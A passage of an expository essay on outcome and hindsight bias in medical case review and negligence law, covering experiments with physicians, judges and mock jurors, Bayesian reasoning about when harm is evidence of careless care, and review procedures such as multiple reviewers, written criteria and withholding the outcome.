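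This makes it hard to detect outcome bias by asking reviewers to explain their verdicts. The explanations can be accurate, since the trainee did miss a diagnosis, even while the outcome influences how many faults the reviewer looks for and determines how much weight to give them. Van Sassen and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Zwaan and others in which physicians found twice as many errors in an ambiguous case when the diagnosis turned out to be wrong.

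After writing their comments, the supervisors scored the trainees again without referring to their first scores, and the averages barely changed. The researchers had not asked them to imagine a different outcome, so the result shows only that writing feedback did not remove the bias.

### A survey in which the outcome hardly mattered

A survey of physicians in Iowa points the other way. Relias Media's *Physician surveys could be used in malpractice cases* reports that Arthur Hartz and colleagues wanted to replace the conflicting opinions of paid expert witnesses with the answers of many ordinary doctors. They wrote one-page summaries of malpractice cases in which a doctor had missed a diagnosis or not referred the patient to a specialist, and asked physicians whether they would have made the referral. Of the family physicians they contacted, 219 responded, or about 63 percent.

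The researchers used three closed cases, one active case and three altered versions of two of the closed cases. The share of physicians who would have referred the patient barely changed when the researchers altered the patient's outcome, but changed substantially when they altered the symptoms. We would expect this pattern if reviewers judged a decision by the information available at the time.

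The physicians also approved of the care in some cases that ended badly and criticized it in some that ended well. One patient had unusual symptoms of heart disease and died of a heart attack, but most physicians thought the doctor had acted adequately. A young woman survived a late diagnosis of appendicitis, and 80 percent thought her doctor's care was inadequate. These cases differ in much more than their outcomes, so comparing them does not measure outcome bias.

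In the survey, each version went to a separate group, with an average of about 31 family physicians responding per group. Comparing two groups of that size would very probably reveal a 40-point drop like the one in the Dutch abdominal pain case, but it would miss a true difference of 20 points more often than not. The researchers also altered symptoms in at least one of the three new versions, so at most two could have tested the outcome alone. They may also have happened to choose cases that, like the headache case, are resistant to outcome bias.

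A more interesting explanation is that Hartz and colleagues asked the Iowa physicians what they themselves would have done, while Caplan's anaesthesiologists and Plaum's physicians rated somebody else's care. A physician may have a fairly stable habit of referring patients with certain symptoms, and learning that one patient died might not change it. Knowing the outcome can more easily influence a judgement about whether another doctor acted acceptably.

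*A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias* (Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) offers some tentative evidence for this. In focus groups, doctors discussed a patient's risk of harming himself or others. Halfway through, the researchers revealed that the case had ended in suicide, homicide or no serious incident. The doctors kept their preferred treatment plans but assessed the case differently. Those who learned that there had been no serious incident viewed the original plan far more favourably. Those who learned of a homicide drew attention to passages about risk to others that they had previously given less weight.

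These are preliminary results from only ten doctors. They had also stated their preferred plans before learning the outcome and may have wanted to stay consistent with them. The Iowa physicians had not committed to a plan beforehand, so the two studies together make the explanation plausible but do not establish it.

Another possible explanation is that all the Iowa cases ended badly. If a physician knows that a case led to a malpractice claim, changing the injury from severe to mild does not remove the suspicion that the doctor missed something. Hindsight could then lead more physicians to say they would have made the referral, whichever version they read, and comparing the versions would not reveal this effect. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Caplan and colleagues also compared severe injuries with mild ones, and severity strongly affected their reviewers' judgments.

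The Iowa result is good evidence that the outcome does not always sway physicians, and it gives some reason to ask reviewers what they would have done. But physicians' answers may not match their practice. Most of those surveyed also assumed that other doctors would make the same referral decision they would, even when their own choice was unusual. One reviewer's answer to "would you have referred this patient?" is therefore weak evidence of the standard of care, even if the outcome did not influence the answer.

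### What a vignette leaves out

These experiments can isolate the effect of an outcome because the researchers keep everything else the same. Real reviewers work under different conditions, which could make the effect larger or smaller.

A vignette gives every reviewer the same short list of facts. In van Sassen's experiment, the outcome came at the end, after the supervisors had read about the trainee's decisions. A hospital reviewer often knows about the death or injury before opening the record, and must choose which of its many pages to read closely. If she knows that the man's appendix ruptured, she may search the nursing notes for signs of worsening pain and pay less attention to the normal test results. A vignette cannot measure this effect because its author has already chosen the facts.

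Real records also have gaps. A doctor may not have written down whether he pressed on the patient's abdomen, and a bad outcome can sometimes be fair evidence of what he did or failed to do. When a vignette describes the care completely, a change in the rating is much easier to identify as bias. We therefore cannot use the size of the change in these experiments to estimate how much of the outcome's influence on real reviews is mistaken.

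Other differences might make real reviewers more careful. They can ask the doctor for an explanation, consult a guideline or discuss the case with colleagues, and they know that their verdict may affect someone's career. Plaum and colleagues expected physicians to complete six vignettes, two of them on a different subject, in 20 to 30 minutes. A reviewer who spends an hour on one record might notice more reasons for the doctor's choice, but she would also have more time to find faults that nobody would have looked for if the patient had gone home well.

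## When a bad outcome is evidence of a bad decision

It is only a bias to rate care worse after a bad outcome if the outcome should not count. The argument that it should not has four steps:

1. A decision is good or bad depending on how well it fits the information and options available when somebody makes it.
2. Nobody knows the outcome at that time.
3. So the outcome cannot make the decision better or worse.
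4. A reviewer should therefore give the decision the same rating whatever the outcome.

The first three steps are sound, but the fourth does not follow from them. Harm does not make a decision bad, but it can be a sign of a bad decision, just as a fever is a sign of infection without causing it. Reviewers usually have to work out what the doctor did and knew from an incomplete record. If carelessness leads to harm more often than careful practice does, harm is some evidence of carelessness.

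Hershey and Baron, who demonstrated outcome bias in 1988, later asked when it is justified to judge a decision by its result (*Judgment by outcomes*, 1992). According to a reply by Lipshitz (*Judgment by Outcomes*, 1995), they criticised research on the subject for failing to establish that such judgments are biased. Lipshitz objects that their criticism rests on a probabilistic version of the fallacy of affirming the consequent. The ordinary version would be to argue that because careless care leads to harm, and there was harm, the care was careless.

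Harm can be evidence that a decision was careless without proving it, so the objection holds only against a reviewer who treats harm as proof.

### How far harm should raise suspicion

Suppose 10 percent of doctors are careless. Harm follows careless care in 30 percent of cases and careful care in 15 percent. If each doctor treats one patient, 1,000 patients would divide like this:

| | Harm | No harm | Total |
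|---|---|---|---|
| Careless care | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Careful care | 135 | 765 | 900 |
| Total | 165 | 835 | 1,000 |

Of the 165 patients who suffered harm, 30 had a careless doctor, so learning of the harm should raise a reviewer's estimate of the probability of carelessness from 10 to 18 percent. A reviewer who judged the doctor careless in all 165 cases would be wrong about 135 of them. A good outcome should lower the estimate only slightly, to about 8 percent.

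Bayes' rule gives the same answer without a table:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the care was careless, divided by its probability if the care was careful. Here it is 30 ÷ 15, or 2. This doubles the odds of carelessness from 1:9 to 2:9, a probability of 2 in 11, or about 18 percent.

The probability of a bad decision after a bad outcome can be much higher than this. *Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the Columbia Law Review, describes 200 hypothetical decisions, half of them bad. Three-quarters of the bad decisions and one-quarter of the good ones turn out badly, so a bad outcome raises the probability of a bad decision from 50 to 75 percent. The likelihood ratio is 3, not much higher than 2, so the probability is far above 18 percent mainly because half the decisions were bad to begin with.

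Some complications are almost no evidence of carelessness. If harm followed careless care in 16 percent of cases and careful care in 15 percent, learning that harm occurred would raise the probability of carelessness from 10 percent to just under 11 percent.

Reviewers must also avoid counting the harm twice. If a hospital knows from past reviews that 18 percent of harmed patients received careless care, that figure already reflects the harm. A reviewer who started from 18 percent and doubled the odds because of the harm would wrongly get 31 percent.

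An outcome can also be evidence of how likely it was beforehand, as in Fischhoff's example of the four military campaigns. How much we should learn from one event depends on what we already knew. Suppose the 2 percent figure for the man with dull abdominal pain came from 1,000 earlier patients, 20 of whom had appendicitis. Adding his case makes it 21 out of 1,001, which is still about 2 percent. But if a reviewer had no figures and thought 2 percent and 10 percent equally plausible, the man's case would make 10 percent five times as plausible as 2 percent.

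A reviewer who knows the outcome has learned something about the risk that the doctor could not have known. *Hindsight Evidence* therefore requires two steps before the outcome counts against someone's estimate of a risk. The outcome must suggest that the estimate was wrong, and the error must suggest that the estimate was unreasonable. The second step is often weak in medicine, because a careful doctor can easily underestimate a risk that the available findings did not reveal.

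### When the record already shows the care

Harm is evidence of carelessness only if the reviewer is unsure what the doctor did or knew. Suppose a video shows the whole consultation and the reviewer has all the information the doctor had. She can judge the care directly. She may still find it hard to decide whether the care was acceptable, but knowing about the harm doesn't help, because patients who receive exactly this care face the same risk whether or not she judges it careless. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the harm should not change her estimate of the probability that the doctor was careless.

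Most records fall somewhere between a full video and no information, and the better the record is, the less a reviewer can learn from the outcome. The first man's doctor wrote that his abdomen was soft. If 3 percent of doctors who write this have not examined the patient properly, and harm is twice as likely when they have not, the rupture raises the probability that the examination was poor from 3 to about 6 percent.

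*Hindsight Evidence* distinguishes facts from judgment. An outcome can help establish what happened, but once the facts are settled, it should not affect whether the conduct is judged reasonable.

In *Sherrod v. Berry*, a 1988 American case, a police officer had stopped two men after a robbery. He shot the driver dead when the driver reached into his coat. The officer described a quick movement, as if the driver were going for a weapon, but other witnesses disputed this. The driver turned out to be unarmed. Most of the appeal judges held that this was irrelevant, because the jury must not have more information than the officer had when he fired. The dissenting judges thought the fact that the driver was unarmed could help the jury decide what kind of movement he had made and whether to believe the officer.

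I think the dissenters were right about this. An unarmed man is less likely than an armed one to move as if he were drawing a gun, so the lack of a weapon is evidence against the officer's account. But if a video had shown exactly the movement the officer described, the jury would have learned nothing more from the lack of a weapon about whether it was reasonable to shoot.

A ruptured appendix is likewise some reason to doubt a doctor who says the patient's abdomen was soft but wrote nothing down.

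### How much of the bias this can excuse

Baron and Hershey found that participants rated decisions lower after bad outcomes. Missing information cannot justify these lower ratings, because the participants understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision-maker.

The excuse is more plausible for the physicians in Caplan's and Plaum's experiments, because they read short case summaries without being told the odds of harm. They could reasonably have wondered whether the summary left out a mistake. In Plaum's abdominal pain case, learning of the perforated appendix raised the share of physicians who judged the care inadequate from 16 to 56 percent. If we treat these shares as probabilities, the change is justified only if a perforation is almost seven times as likely after inadequate care as after adequate care.

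That seems too much to infer when every physician read the same description of the care. But shares of physicians are not really probabilities. If many of them were already close to rejecting the care, a smaller and more reasonable change of mind could have led them to reject it. Some of the shift may therefore be justified, although probably not most of it.

### How negligence law judges conduct

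Courts face the same difficulty as hospital reviewers, because people sue for negligence after something has gone wrong. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) explain in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* that a person who sues must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused damage. The court must judge whether there was a breach by what the defendant knew or should have known beforehand.

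Luck still affects who has to pay. The doctor who sent the feverish man home without examining him was careless even though the man recovered. But because he recovered, there was no damage to sue over.

Lawyers often describe reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Somebody who fails to take a precaution may be negligent if

cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the loss

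Suppose a city could pay a bridge operator $100,000 to work through the winter and prevent a flood that would cause $1,000,000 of damage. The expected loss exceeds the operator's pay only if the chance of a flood is above 10 percent. At 6 percent, the expected loss is $60,000, so the city can reasonably decide not to hire the operator. But if a flood happens and hindsight leads a juror to put the earlier chance at 15 percent, the expected loss becomes $150,000 and the city looks negligent.

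This calculation assumes the operator would prevent every flood. If she could prevent only half, the city would have to hire her only if the chance of a flood exceeded 20 percent.

The decision whether to scan a patient has the same structure, although doctors rarely put the costs and losses in dollars.

### Accidents that speak for themselves

The legal rule of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") also treats an outcome as evidence. It allows a court to infer negligence from an accident of a kind that does not ordinarily happen without negligence, usually only if the defendant controlled whatever caused it. A common medical example is a sponge left inside a patient after surgery. The patient was unconscious and cannot say what went wrong, but the sponge is strong evidence that somebody was careless.

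Bayes' rule shows why this case differs from a ruptured appendix. Suppose 10 percent of operations are careless, and surgeons leave a sponge behind in 1 in 1,000 careless operations but only 1 in 200,000 careful ones. The likelihood ratio is 200, so finding a sponge raises the probability of carelessness from 10 to 96 percent. If only 1 percent of operations were careless, finding one would still raise the probability to 67 percent.

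A rare accident is evidence of negligence only if negligence makes it more likely. If a severe allergic reaction happens once in 100,000 operations whether or not the staff are careful, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the reaction is no evidence of negligence. A reviewer who thinks "this almost never happens with good care" should also ask how often it happens with bad care.

*Hindsight Evidence* argues that this general approach to outcomes justifies the rule but also makes it partly unnecessary. If courts already gave outcomes their proper weight, they would have less need for a special rule for the clearest cases.

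### Mock trials

Kamin and Rachlinski tested whether people can apply the Hand formula after an accident. They played a 30-minute recording with slides to 76 Stanford students. One group watched a city committee decide whether to hire a bridge operator for the winter. The other two groups watched a trial held after the city had not hired an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. Six witnesses gave almost identical evidence in every version.

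The costs were the same as in the bridge example, and the students were told to base their decision on whether the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10 percent. At the trial, the judge told them to use only the information available when the city made its decision.

At the hearing, 24 percent of the students (6 of 25) thought the city should hire the operator. At the trials, 57 percent (29 of 51) held the city responsible for not hiring the operator. In one of the two trial groups, the judge warned the students about hindsight and asked them to imagine how events might have turned out differently, but this made almost no difference.

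The groups were small, so the true gap could plausibly be from about 11 to 54 percentage points. The students may also have treated the trial as a search for somebody to blame, whereas the hearing was about planning for the future. Kamin and Rachlinski reply that everyone had to base the decision on the probability of a flood, and that the trial groups gave higher estimates. But they acknowledge that some students may have first decided who should win, then chosen a probability above or below 10 percent to match.

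Part of the change could also have been reasonable. One dock inspector testified that no boats had broken loose in winter during his ten years there, while a retired inspector remembered four or five in 40 years. The flood happened after a barge broke loose and lodged under the bridge, which makes the retired inspector's account somewhat more believable. The students could fairly have used the flood to decide which inspector to trust about the past, but not to assume that the city should have predicted this particular flood.

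In *Determinations of Negligence and the Hindsight Bias* (Labine and Labine, 1996), 297 local residents read about therapists treating potentially dangerous patients. In different versions, the patient became violent, the patient did not become violent, or the outcome was not given. People who read that the patient became violent were more likely to find the therapist negligent. They also rated the violence as more foreseeable and the therapist's actions as less reasonable.

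According to Peters (1999), *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability*, the therapists in these cases had already taken some precautions, such as alerting the police. The question was whether they should have done more, and reviewers often have to decide the same thing about a doctor. Labine and Labine consider their results consistent with an earlier estimate that, when a task is unfamiliar, knowing the outcome may change the decisions of as many as 18 to 27 percent of people.

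Peters also describes a real case that Labine and Labine thought hindsight might have influenced. A psychiatric patient shot his mother when she tried to stop him from firing a shotgun. The only evidence that he had threatened her before was a note from an emergency room visit two years earlier, recording that he "keeps threatening his mother for money." The court decided that she was a foreseeable victim. To test that decision, we would need to know how many patients have similar notes in their records and never attack anyone.

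### Professional judges and the limits of the evidence

Hindsight can bias judges as well as students and local residents, even though judges have to set aside what they know in other cases too. In a 2016 experiment summarised in Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, Oeberst and Goeckenjan randomly chose which of 84 German judges learned the outcome of a criminal case. Those who knew it considered the harm more foreseeable and were more likely to find negligence. A statistical analysis suggested that they found negligence more often because the harm seemed more foreseeable.

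These judges were about 31 years old on average and had one to eight years of trial experience, so more senior judges might respond differently. Knowing the outcome made no significant difference when the researchers asked whether some harm in general was foreseeable. The researchers suspect the two groups understood this question differently, because judges who knew the outcome would have thought of that particular harm. Earlier studies of judges were few and their results inconsistent, so this experiment shows that legal training does not guarantee protection against hindsight bias, but not how often judges make the mistake.

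Peters warns against assuming that verdicts in real trials are equally biased. Jurors discuss the case, hear fuller evidence and know their decision matters. Some other tendencies, such as distrust of the motives of people who sue, favour defendants. These could offset hindsight bias across verdicts overall, but would not necessarily correct any particular verdict.

He also points out that researchers had not tested whether foresight or hindsight estimates are closer to the true risk. In a study by Hastie and colleagues that The Jury Expert describes, people who had not read about an accident put its probability at 34 percent on average, compared with 59 percent for those who had. The difference shows that knowing about the accident affected people's estimates, but the true probability could have been closer to 59 percent.

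If people underestimate risks before an accident, hindsight could sometimes give a better estimate for deciding which precautions to take in future. It would still be unfair to judge a defendant by that estimate if they could not reasonably have reached it at the time.

### Moral luck

Some people think the outcome should affect blame even if we learn nothing new about the decision from it. Suppose Frank and Su drive to work equally carefully. Frank hits and kills a child who runs in front of his car, while Su arrives without incident. Philosophers call it moral luck if Frank deserves more blame than Su because of something neither controlled.

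Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel shaped the modern debate about whether luck should affect how we judge people in the 1970s. Williams thought that a driver who kills a child through no fault of his own should feel a kind of regret that a bystander would not. Nagel described a conflict between our habit of judging people partly by results and the principle that they are responsible only for what they control. He did not think ignoring results would easily resolve this conflict, because luck also affects people's characters and the situations they face. If we excused everything that depended on luck, we might have little left to blame anyone for.

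One reply is that we blame Frank more because the death makes us suspect he was driving less carefully, or makes the danger look greater than it was. If so, the difference in blame should disappear once we know that both drivers took the same risk with the same care.

Kneer and Skoczeń tested this kind of explanation in ten experiments with 2,043 people (*Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*). In the first, 169 people read about a farmer whose workers lived near a river that had flooded two years earlier. She decided that the river would not flood this year and spent the money for flood protection on new kitchens. In one version the river stayed low, and in the other a storm that "nobody saw coming" flooded the houses and killed a worker and his two children.

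People who read about the deaths thought the flood had been more likely and the farmer had less reason to expect a dry year. They also judged her more negligent, more blameworthy and more deserving of punishment. The effect was large for blame (d = 0.70) and larger for punishment (d = 1.18).

Kneer and Skoczeń then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through other judgments. The outcome affected blame almost entirely through whether people thought the farmer had good reason to expect no flood and whether they judged her negligent. After accounting for these judgments, the outcome had no significant remaining effect on blame. For punishment, about two-thirds of the outcome's effect remained after accounting for how likely people thought a flood was and how negligent they judged the farmer.

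This suggests that people blame the farmer more after the flood mainly because they think she should have foreseen it. But the analysis cannot show which judgment came first. People who already wanted to blame her might have called the flood foreseeable to justify blaming her, much as some of Kamin and Rachlinski's students may have chosen a probability to fit their verdict.

In a second experiment, 84 people read both versions side by side, with a different farmer in each. About 80 percent gave the two farmers the same negligence rating, and about as many gave the two floods nearly the same probability. More than 60 percent assigned both farmers the same blame. Kneer and Skoczeń conclude that most people do not think the outcome should affect these judgments, and that the differences in the first experiment were therefore mostly errors.

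The comparison does not completely rule out that people used the outcome reasonably. Someone who reads only about the flood might fairly conclude that the river was more dangerous than it first seemed. Someone who reads both versions learns that the same situation ended once with a flood and once without, so they have reason to give both farmers the same estimate. But negligence depended on whether the farmer should have been aware of a substantial risk, and a storm that nobody foresaw is poor evidence that she should have been.

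However, only 49 percent of the people who compared the two farmers thought they deserved the same punishment, so about half distinguished between them even though they could see that the decisions were identical. Correcting people's estimates of what was foreseeable might therefore remove much of the difference in blame, but a disciplinary panel might still be inclined to punish one doctor more than another for the same mistake.

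## Review procedures that reduce bias and disagreement

Averaging several reviewers' ratings reduces their independent errors but not an error they all share, such as hindsight bias. Suppose that knowing about a death leads every reviewer to rate it 20 points too high on a 100-point scale of preventability, and that their independent errors have a standard deviation of 24 points. The typical error of the average rating is then

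typical error = √(shared error² + independent error² ÷ number of reviewers)

| | 1 reviewer | 4 reviewers | 12 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared error of 20 points | 31 | 23 | 21 |
| Shared error of 10 points | 26 | 16 | 12 |
| No shared error | 24 | 12 | 7 |

When the shared error is 20 points, using twelve reviewers instead of one reduces the typical error from 31 points to 21, and adding more reviewers cannot bring it below 20. Halving the shared error does little for a single reviewer, whose independent error is still large, but with twelve reviewers it cuts the typical error from 21 points to 12. A hospital therefore needs to reduce both shared and independent error, and most remedies address only one of them.

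### More reviewers

In *Combining ratings from multiple physician reviewers helped to overcome the uncertainty*, Forster, O'Rourke and Shojania (2007) studied how much extra opinions help in deciding whether care caused a patient's poor outcome. Three physicians rated each case independently. Using latent class analysis, they estimated that a reviewer recognised 86 percent of adverse events and correctly ruled out an adverse event in 94 percent of other cases.

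Forster and colleagues then simulated reviews of 10,000 cases. When 3 percent of the cases were adverse events, a case that a single reviewer flagged had only a 31 percent chance of being one. If two of three reviewers flagged it, the chance was 51 percent, which is consistent with the third reviewer disagreeing. If all three flagged it, the same arithmetic gives a chance of about 99 percent.

That last figure assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent. Suppose instead that all three reviewers wrongly flag the same 2 percent of harmless cases, perhaps because a trivial lapse came just before a death. In 1,000 cases, all three would flag about 19 of the 30 real adverse events and about 19 harmless cases, so a unanimous finding of an adverse event would be right only about half the time.

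Reviewers in practice may also be less accurate than these three. In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating* (Forster, Taljaard and colleagues, 2012), 30 American and Canadian physicians rated the same 319 reports of patients who had done badly after leaving hospital. The most lenient physician blamed care in 7 percent of the cases and the harshest in 68 percent. All 30 agreed that seven cases were due to the patient's illness, but there was no case in which all 30 blamed care. Neither the physicians' experience nor their attitude to patient safety explained the differences.

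The researchers calculated that three average reviewers must all agree before a hospital can be 95 percent certain that care caused the harm. That figure depends on their estimate that nearly half of these cases were adverse events. If only 3 percent had been, three average reviewers who all blamed care would be right about 62 percent of the time. Requiring three reviewers to agree could therefore be reliable for a group of suspicious cases but unreliable for ordinary admissions.

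Their model also implies that a case is more than 99 percent certain to be an adverse event if only 14 of the 30 physicians say so. The model assumes that an average reviewer wrongly blames care in only 17 percent of harmless cases, so 14 independent false alarms would be extremely unlikely. But one misleading detail could easily fool all 14 physicians. Forster and colleagues acknowledge that in this kind of analysis "agreement defines accuracy", so reviewers who all made the same mistake would appear accurate.

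### Discussion between reviewers

Many hospitals ask reviewers who disagree to discuss the case. Discussion may help when one reviewer has overlooked a blood result that the other noticed, but in a study by Hofer and colleagues (2000), cited by Klein and colleagues, it mostly made reviewers agree with their partners and not with other reviewers. In the study, 13 American physicians rated records independently, discussed them in pairs and rated them again. On whether care had caused the patient's problem, reliability rose from 0.46 to 0.71 within pairs, but only from 0.36 to 0.40 between physicians from different pairs.

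*The inter-rater agreement of retrospective assessments of adverse events does not improve* (Zegers, de Bruijne and colleagues, 2009) reports the same difficulty in the Dutch national record review. Two physicians independently read each of 4,272 records, and their kappa for whether an adverse event had occurred was 0.64. A second pair repeated the whole process, including the discussion of disagreements, for 119 records. Kappa between the two pairs' final verdicts was only 0.25 (95 percent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.45).

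We would expect the final verdicts to agree better than the first impressions, since two people contributed to each verdict. One possible explanation is that physicians who regularly review together come to judge alike, even when they read a record separately. Before discussing a case, Hofer's physicians also agreed more with their partners than with other reviewers.

Discussion did have a large effect on the number of adverse events. In an earlier summary of the Dutch results, Zegers and colleagues (2008) report that the first physicians found 592 events, the second physicians found 621, and the total after discussion was 663. The reviewers established 46 percent of the 663 only through the consensus procedure. Some of these may have been real events that one physician had missed. But given how poorly the pairs agreed, other pairs would probably have settled many of these cases differently.

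Even if two pairs of reviewers discuss a case carefully and follow the procedure perfectly, they may still disagree. *The reliability of adverse events determination with patient record review* (Zegers, de Bruyne and colleagues, 2007) notes that there is often no agreed standard of good practice for patients with several complex illnesses, and that records are often incomplete.

Hospitals can still use discussion to correct factual oversights, but they should collect independent ratings first. Otherwise a persuasive reviewer can lead the others to make the same error she did, and averaging the ratings afterwards will not remove it. Discussion also does not protect against hindsight bias if all the reviewers know how the case ended.

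### Written criteria

Explicit criteria might reduce disagreement by making reviewers answer the same narrow questions. *Methods for evaluating adverse drug event preventability in emergency department patients* (Woo, Cragg and colleagues, 2018) tested this on 1,356 cases of harm from medicines. A pharmacist and a physician independently judged each case in three ways: by their own view of best practice, a definition based on errors and avoidable risks, and an 18-question algorithm.

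The algorithm barely improved agreement on whether the harm was preventable (kappa was 0.55, compared with 0.53 for best practice). This may be partly because many of its questions still required judgment, such as whether a drug was "inappropriate for the patient's clinical condition".

But the algorithm greatly changed how certain the verdicts were. Reviewers called 6.4 percent of the events definitely preventable when they relied on best practice, and 45.2 percent when they used the algorithm. The algorithm automatically rated an event definitely preventable if the reviewer answered yes to any one of several questions. Of the 508 such answers, 144 were to a question about whether the record contained a toxic drug level or a similarly abnormal test result. Some patients taking warfarin, which slows clotting, arrived with abnormal clotting tests because of an illness nobody could have predicted,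 but the algorithm still classified the harm as definitely preventable.

An abnormal result like this is part of the outcome, so asking about it builds hindsight into the form. Two reviewers who follow the form will agree, but they will make the same mistake. It would be better to ask about things the doctor could have done or known at the time, such as whether he examined the patient's abdomen. Zegers and colleagues suggest writing detailed checklists for particular departments or groups of patients. Forster and colleagues doubt that anyone could write explicit criteria for most types of adverse event, because patients and treatments vary too much.

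Some other ways of increasing agreement could also leave accuracy unchanged or reduce it. *A framework to assess patient-reported adverse outcomes arising during hospitalization* recommends all-or-none ratings because they leave little room for disagreement. If researchers use a scale instead, it recommends choosing reviewers with similar training from the same institution. But an all-or-none rating hides the difference between a close call and an obvious case, and reviewers from one hospital may all accept the same bad local habit. For comparing hospitals, Manaseki-Holland and colleagues instead recommend mixing reviewers and records more or less at random across the health system, which rules out using only a hospital's own staff.

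### Warnings and rival explanations

The easiest remedy for hindsight bias is to tell reviewers to ignore the outcome, but such instructions had little effect in Fischhoff's experiments or in Kamin and Rachlinski's mock trial, where the warning came from the judge. Roese and Vohs describe the bias as an inability to recapture the uncertainty that people felt before the event. A reviewer may therefore be unable to follow the warning even after accepting it and trying.

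Some recent advice still relies mainly on awareness of bias. Meguerdichian, Trottier and colleagues list hindsight among six biases that they think are common when instructors discuss a simulated emergency with trainees (*When common cognitive biases impact debriefing conversations*, 2024). They hope that instructors who know about the biases can start to correct them, but they give illustrative examples rather than experimental evidence.

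Making people argue for other possibilities seems to work better. In *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias*, Arkes, Guilmette and colleagues (1988) gave 194 neuropsychologists a case history and asked for the probability of three diagnoses. Some did not know the answer, while others were told that one of the diagnoses was correct and asked to estimate what they would have said without knowing this. Some participants in each group also had to give one reason why each diagnosis might be correct. Among those who knew the answer, hindsight bias was less common in participants who had to give reasons, but it did not disappear.

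A reviewer of the man with dull abdominal pain could do the same by writing down one reason each to suspect a stomach infection, constipation and appendicitis. To argue for an infection, she would have to look again at the soft abdomen and normal blood tests, which she might otherwise forget once she knows about the rupture. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes research by Hirt and Markman in which considering any alternative outcome had benefits similar to considering the opposite one, so she doesn't have to argue for the exact opposite of what happened.

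In the mock trial, however, the judge's request to imagine other endings did not help. Perhaps people have to write down specific reasons, because they can comply with a request to imagine alternatives without much thought. Asking for too many reasons might also increase the bias. If people judge how likely something was by how easily they can explain it, a reviewer who struggles to find ten reasons to suspect a stomach infection might become more convinced that appendicitis was obvious.

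The emergency medicine review adds that little evidence supports using this strategy to improve clinical reasoning. The strategy also addresses only hindsight bias, not outcome bias.

### Hiding the outcome

To keep the outcome from swaying a reviewer's judgment of the man's first visit, a hospital could give her a copy of his record that ends at the point where the doctor sent him home. She would write down how likely she thinks each diagnosis is, what she would have done and whether the doctor's plan was acceptable. She would then read the rest of the record and decide whether there was harm, whether care caused it and whether different care would have prevented it.

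Dawson and colleagues divided their case conferences in a similar way, as *Hindsight* describes. Plaum's experiment suggests how much difference this could make. In the abdominal pain case, physicians who did not know the outcome were almost twice as likely to approve of the care as those who knew the appendix had perforated.

Hiding the outcome from reviewers removes a bias but can expose disagreement that the bias concealed, so a hospital should not judge this procedure by whether it increases agreement. In Plaum's trauma case, 31 percent of physicians approved of the care without knowing the outcome, and 9 percent approved when they knew it was bad. Two randomly chosen physicians would therefore agree 57 percent of the time if neither knew the outcome and 84 percent of the time if they both knew it.

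Blinding can hide identifying details from reviewers while leaving the outcome visible. The protocol *How safe are our paediatric emergency departments* hides the child's name and sex, the treating physician, the hospital and the time of the visit. Reviewers must still know what happened to the child, because they have to decide whether care caused it. Hiding the other details may prevent favouritism towards a colleague or a hospital, but not hindsight bias.

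*The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts* (Robertson and Yokum, 2012) tested how jurors respond to expert witnesses who do not know which side requested their opinion. In the experiment, 275 mock jurors watched a video of a staged malpractice trial. They found the blinded experts more credible, and Robertson and Yokum report that such an expert doubled the odds of a verdict for the side she supported. The experiment did not test whether blinded experts judge care more accurately.

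Courts can hide part of the outcome by splitting a trial into stages, so that jurors decide whether the doctor was negligent before they hear how badly the patient was hurt. This would remove the influence of severity, which affected the anaesthesiologists in Caplan's study. But jurors would still know that the patient had been injured, because otherwise there would be no trial.

It is also hard to hide an outcome completely. A doctor may write or expand a note after learning that a patient has returned, and a later letter may describe the first visit in light of the final diagnosis. If the person who cuts the record for review knows about the rupture, she may stop at the decision that now looks most important, which would draw the reviewer's attention to it. A fixed rule, such as stopping whenever a patient goes home, would reveal less about the outcome.

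Withholding the later part of the record also removes legitimate evidence, since a ruptured appendix is some reason to doubt an examination that the doctor never wrote down. A sensible compromise would let the reviewer change her verdict after reading the rest, provided she states what she learned about what the doctor did or knew. She could cite notes from the second visit showing that the patient had already reported a fever, but she could cite the rupture only if she explained what it revealed about the first examination. The hospital should keep both verdicts so that others can see what changed.

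### Cases that ended well

If a hospital reviews only patients who were harmed, reviewers can guess the outcome even if someone carefully edits the record to hide it. Including patients who recovered makes the outcome harder to guess. It also finds poor care that did no harm, which is why Plaum and colleagues recommend it. For example, reviewers could then see the case of the feverish man whose doctor never examined him.

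A hospital could give the reviewer records of other patients who came with dull abdominal pain, a soft abdomen and normal blood tests. Patients chosen at random would mostly be too different to help with the man's case. If 2 percent of similar patients have appendicitis, most of the records would be of people without it. After reading several, the reviewer would see how ordinary the man looked on the first evening and how often other doctors ordered a scan. The records are better evidence of normal practice than her own guess, although normal practice can be poor.

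The main drawback is the time required. A hospital that wanted twelve reviews of each of 50 deaths would need 600 reviews a year, and adding one comparison patient for each death would double that. Measuring the bias in a small sample would take less time. The hospital could randomly assign reviewers to be told or not told the outcome of a case, as Plaum and colleagues did, then compare their ratings. This would estimate how far knowing the outcome shifts its reviewers' judgments, which kappa cannot measure.

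### Rating the care instead of preventability

Manaseki-Holland and colleagues propose that reviewers rate how good the care was instead of estimating whether a death was preventable. They call estimating after the fact the probability that a death could have been prevented "a hubristic endeavour". Such an estimate requires reviewers to imagine what would have happened under different care, and physicians are not very good even at estimating the prognosis of real patients. Reviewers can distinguish better cases from worse ones to some extent, which may be enough to compare hospitals, follow changes over time and find dangers that other doctors should know about.

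US veterans' hospitals already ask a similar question. According to *Is There a Relationship Between Facility Peer Review Findings and Quality* (2022), their reviewers can record that most experienced and competent clinicians "would" or "might" have managed a case differently. A better question does not solve every problem, however. The article also notes earlier concerns that such reviews could be biased, unreliable or used to punish people.

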